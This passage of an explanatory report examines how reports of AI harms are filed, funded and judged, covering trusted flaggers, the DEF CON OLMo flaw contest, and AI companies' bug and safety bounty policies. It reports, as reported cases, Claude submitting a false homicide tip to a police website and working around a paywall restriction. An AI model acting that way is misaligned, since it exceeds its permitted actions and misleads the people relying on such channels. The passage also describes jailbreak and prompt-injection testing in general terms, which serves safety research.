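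The platforms add to the work. One interviewee could report only 10 links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour, and another could send Meta only 20. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations ran into a similar limit with a form that took ten entries, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. Facebook took seven days to act on one of the federation's reports about a fake shop, and AliExpress deleted nothing after any of the federation's three reports in 2025.

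The best figures on the burden of reporting come from e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026). The French charity, which runs a helpline for children and young people, spends an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each report. At that rate, the 1,946 requests it sent as a trusted flagger in 2025 would take about 1,900 to 2,400 hours, more than one person's working year. TikTok removed the content in 83% of cases, Instagram in 55.5% and X in 23%. At the same rate, each successful removal took the charity about an hour and a quarter to an hour and a half on TikTok, and between four and five and a half hours on X.

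Those rates do not show who was right when a platform refused, and the complaints about X may have been harder cases. Still, vetting did not guarantee results, even though the same staff prepared the notices for every platform. Another 2,199 of the charity's removal requests were about private messages, where its trusted status does not apply. A chatbot's private answers would probably fall outside the scheme too.

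Governments could also misuse the status. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek it. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content. Jahangir points out that the Commission's own draft guidelines advise against approving authorities that can issue such orders, because platforms may not be able to tell their notices from their orders. A coalition of 28 rights groups wants the Commission to withdraw the proposal. The same worry would apply to a public body that sorted complaints about chatbots if it could also punish the companies.

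### Ways to fund an independent sorter

The companies whose products prompt the reports are the obvious source of money, but how they pay affects how everyone behaves. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 complaints, 250 of them valid, and must pay $400 for each one that is upheld. The charge gives it a reason to fix its chatbot. But if the developer also sorts the complaints, it can save $50,000 by rejecting half of the valid ones, and more by hiding the complaint form.

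Giving the decision to an independent sorter solves part of the problem but can reverse the bias. If the sorter keeps the $400 for each upheld complaint, it earns nothing for a rejection. At an hour per report and $100 an hour, it breaks even when 25% of complaints are valid. If the rate falls to 5%, it needs $2,000 per upheld complaint, and it will be tempted to uphold doubtful ones to stay open. The developer would also have a strong incentive to withhold the records that prove a complaint.

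The sorter could instead charge the developer for every complaint, whatever the outcome, as Appeals Centre Europe does with social media companies. Its income would then depend on attracting complaints rather than on its verdicts. A rival could also run up a developer's bill by filing false complaints. If the fee were $100, 1,000 of them would cost the developer $100,000 and the rival almost nothing.

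A levy based on size avoids most of these problems. If a sorter handled 100,000 complaints a year for $10 million, a developer with half of all chatbot users would pay $5 million, however many complaints it lost. It would gain nothing from rejecting complaints or making the form hard to find. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Lawmakers could add a modest charge for each upheld complaint and use the proceeds to reduce the next year's levy, so that careless developers pay more and the sorter's income stays the same.

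E-Enfance has proposed something close to this for trusted flaggers. The largest platforms and search engines already pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them, and the charity wants a similar contribution to fund expert reporters. The charity would benefit from its own proposal, but the supervisory fee is a precedent for it. Some of the money would depend on how many qualified reports each organisation sends, which could encourage them to pad their numbers. Martin recalls that in 1902 the colonial government in Hanoi paid for rat tails, and people cut off the tails and let the rats go. E-Enfance would also take account of the quality of the notices and the staff needed to prepare them, which should reduce that risk.

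Company money also raises a question about independence. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had to show it received little or nothing from platforms. The draft EU guidelines are more flexible, according to BVDW's *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026), a response from a German digital industry association. Under them, the test is whether the funding could impair the organisation's judgment. A compulsory levy passed through a regulator should impair it less than a grant that a platform can cancel after an unwelcome report.

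Taxpayers could pay instead, so the sorter wouldn't depend on the companies for money, but its funding would still depend on politics. CISA is the only sponsor of the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The catalogue's federal funding nearly lapsed in April 2025, according to SC Media. A fixed budget also doesn't grow with the number of reports. NIST, the US standards agency, adds technical details to entries in the catalogue. Its backlog passed 30,000 in 2026, and it now adds details only for the most critical flaws, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. A publicly funded sorter of AI complaints would probably also put deaths first, and the parent's report about advice that nobody followed could wait indefinitely.

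Open-source projects need a different arrangement, because many have no revenue to tax. A grant could pay a maintainer for a day of sorting each week. An amount fixed in advance would give the maintainer no financial reason to accept or reject any particular report, whereas payment for each closed report would reward hasty rejections. Grants could also support people who maintain freely downloadable AI models. However, a large company that funds a project might expect its own reports to be handled first.

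## How reports of AI harm differ from copyright notices and bug reports

Nearly all the evidence on how costs affect reporting comes from copyright notices, software bugs and workplace claims. How well it applies to reports of AI harm depends on whether the reporter gains from filing, whether someone else can reproduce the harm, who suffers if the report is false, whether one party can fix the problem, and how much the reporter knows.

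Copyright owners and bug hunters usually file because they expect something for themselves, such as recovered sales, a reward or public credit. A parent who reports an AI harm mostly helps other people's children. The flood of speculative bug reports is therefore a poor guide to what an unpaid complaints form would receive. Employment tribunals are a better guide, because their fees drove away many workers with good claims and little to win.

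### Checking a harm that comes and goes

Someone checking a copyright notice can usually compare the original with the alleged copy, and a good bug report includes a test that makes the program fail. A chatbot's answers vary, so a tester may ask the same question many times without seeing the harmful answer. But if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and a million people ask the question in a week, about 1,000 of them get the dangerous answer.

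This variation also helps dishonest reporters. A company could ask a competitor's chatbot the same question 1,000 times and report only the one bad answer. The screenshot would be genuine, and the competitor's records would confirm that the conversation took place. Only the 999 omitted answers would show that the report was misleading.

Some harms do not appear in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot advises men to ask for a salary of $100,000 on average, and women with the same experience to ask for $95,000. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about $10,000, no single answer looks wrong, and a woman who received one low figure would have no reason to complain. A tester would need about 63 answers for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

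People can also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw, because a flaw is a breach of some policy. A company whose documentation says its chatbot is not for medical questions could reply that the teenager misused it. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of an "implicit" policy, so the parent could answer that no chatbot should tell a child to stop taking prescribed drugs, whatever its documentation says. Somebody would still have to decide what the implicit policy was.

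The seriousness of a flaw can change while a report waits for review. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The rating depends partly on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. In one of the company's examples, a user tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find Log4Shell. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

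### A paid trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried paying for reports of this kind. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately made claims in the model's documentation that it could not meet. Any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope counted as a flaw. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 a report.

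The judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner in OLMo's safety programme. They asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Each report needed something like a small scientific peer review, so the judges started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick checks, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure.

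Many of the hackers were used to software security, where one working attack is enough to prove a flaw. To keep them engaged, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example, while still paying $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them.

A reward of $50 for each reported failure would be hard to sustain. If a script can ask a question for one cent and the model fails once in 1,000 attempts, each failure costs about $10 to find. The owner would be paying five times that amount for as long as the model stayed imperfect, whereas a software company stops paying for a bug once it has fixed it.

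However, McGregor and colleagues believe the early $50 payments kept one security engineer from giving up. He was frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. His total of $2,350 was nearly a third of all the money paid.

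Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. In response, the judges changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, which warned responsible users but did not change what the model would say. A chatbot company could resolve the parent's complaint in the same way, by adding a line about medical advice that teenagers would be unlikely to read. McGregor and colleagues go further, suggesting that a company unable to judge reports about a particular use should prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it.

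The trial had advantages that an ordinary complaints form would lack. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Volunteers helped participants improve weak reports face to face, and the judges could consult legal experts in the room. The judges thought their job was easier because the hackers taking part had similar backgrounds, and they expected companies that serve a wider public to receive more varied reports.

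McGregor and two others who wrote up the trial later helped build FLARE-AI. It supplies the structured form the contest lacked, but it pays reporters nothing. The large AI companies pay, but for a much narrower range of flaws than the DEF CON judges considered.

### What AI companies say they will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that make AI products, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

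| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks the system | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations, or made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The parent's complaint would fall under harmful output or hallucinations. Companies are much more willing to hear about flaws that expose customers' data or the company's own intellectual property, which fits the argument that a company has most reason to pay for reports of flaws that would hurt it too.

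Eight companies justified their exclusions by pointing to a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the behaviour was what they expected from the product, and five said that the problem could not be reproduced. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks might be impossible. It also said that the risk of abuse is often inherent to a product's features. OpenAI said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly".

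This defence has some merit. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, and the DEF CON judges found that rewarding single bad answers quickly becomes unmanageable. But a company can want to know about bad answers without paying for every one. Piao and colleagues recommend a separate safety channel and monitoring of trends, and don't argue that bounties should cover everything.

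The neglected harms are common. Piao and colleagues matched 320 cases in the AI Incident Database to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these cases, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the database comes from news stories, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired security flaw.

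The study also covers only what companies write in their policies, not how they respond. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had repaired some AI flaws even though its policy did not mention them. The policies are also changing quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023.

### Safety bounties in 2026

OpenAI was one of eight companies in the study that sent reports about model behaviour to a separate channel with no reward. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, now pays for some of them. For reports of an attacker hijacking somebody's AI agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. That is a sensible test for an attack, but a dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 conversations would fail it. The company also excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting the model to be rude or to reveal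 something a search engine would find.

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email those to a separate address with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The parent could email that address but might not be able to supply that detail. Anthropic also runs a programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Google likewise sends reports of content that breaks its rules to channels outside its AI bounty, according to Longpre and colleagues.

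Companies have paid well for jailbreaks when they could choose the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, made the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply. An earlier Anthropic bounty offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics, with a focus on weapons of mass destruction.

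Fixed questions make checking much easier, because the company knows in advance what a dangerous answer looks like. A company could run a similar contest on medication, with a pharmacist marking the answers, but it would learn only about dangers it had thought to ask about. The parent's report may concern a danger that nobody at the company had imagined.

### Who pays for a false report

A false copyright notice mostly hurts the user who posted the material, and a false bug report mostly wastes the receiver's time. A false report about a chatbot can waste the company's time and also hurt users, since the company has to investigate it and may block good answers in response.

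The stakes are highest when a government may act on a report. In 2026 a jailbreak technique led to US export controls that affected Anthropic's Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned by July with a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That technique was real, but an exaggerated report could also cause harm if officials acted before anyone checked it.

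Most proposals for discouraging false reports assume that a person files them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

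Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of the killer.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later, called the delay "unacceptable". Two days afterwards, Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, and described their real-world effect as minimal.

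A filing fee or a required login might have stopped this tip, since Anthropic had told the model never to make purchases or log in. But either would also deter human witnesses to a murder, and neither is certain to stop an AI agent. In the same disclosure, Anthropic described cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to get data that a website offered only for a fee.

A penalty for knowingly filing a false report would not fit either, because no employee decided to send the tip. Fining the company operating the model would make more sense, since one more line in the model's instructions might have prevented the submission, but the operator would have to be identified. The police had the tip in their records for weeks without realising that it came from Anthropic, and a less forthcoming operator might never have told them.

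The spam filter worked and put almost no burden on anyone, but a nervous human witness might write something just as vague, and a filter could discard that too. Any open form for AI harms faces the same problem.

### Who can fix it, and who understands it

A host can delete a file and a software maintainer can usually fix a bug, but a chatbot's fault may lie in the underlying model, a safety filter, the instructions a business has added, or the way these fit together. The DEF CON judges discovered this during the contest. OLMo had a separate filter, WildGuard, to catch harmful requests. The judges expected a firm refusal whenever the filter caught one, but the event's software only asked OLMo the question again with an instruction to refuse. Participants could not see this, so some of the failures they blamed on the model came partly from how the organisers had connected it to the filter.

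The parent would be even less likely to find the responsible company. Piao and colleagues recommend that businesses using someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which model they use.

Under Anthropic's May 2026 rules, researchers who find a flaw in one of its services may report similar flaws in other companies' services to those companies, but they still need written confirmation before sharing details of the flaw in Anthropic's service.

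The last difference is in expertise. In software security, the person who understands a flaw usually understands the program too. In AI, one person may know how to test a model and another may know that its answer is dangerous. A nurse could recognise harmful advice about epilepsy drugs without knowing what a model version is, while an engineer could measure how often the advice appears without realising that stopping the drug suddenly can kill. If a company required a technical demonstration, as many bounties do, it would turn away the nurse and still need a pharmacist to judge the engineer's report.

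The table compares four parties who might report that a chatbot advises teenagers to stop taking prescribed drugs. The researcher and the rival firm have something to gain from reporting, as people do when they claim a bug bounty or enforce a copyright. The employee has the best evidence but may lose their job for using it, because legal protection for AI company staff is patchy.

| | Parent | Security researcher | Rival firm | Company employee |
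|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain from filing | Very little; other families benefit most | A reward or credit, if the company accepts this kind of flaw | Customers, if the competitor's chatbot suffers | Usually none, and possible retaliation |
| Can a stranger reproduce the harm? | Rarely, from one conversation | Often, if the researcher records every attempt | Perhaps, but the rival may have hidden the good answers | Yes, with access to the company's records |
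| Who suffers if the report is false? | The company, and users who lose good answers | The company, mostly in staff time | The competitor and its users | The employer, and any colleagues whom the report blames |
| Can one party fix it? | Perhaps, but the parent may not know which | Not always; several developers may share the flaw | Usually the competitor, perhaps with its model supplier | Often the employer, if managers agree |
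| Expertise | Knows the child and the circumstances | Knows how to test models, but may not know medicine | Knows the product and the market | Knows the system and how often the advice appears |
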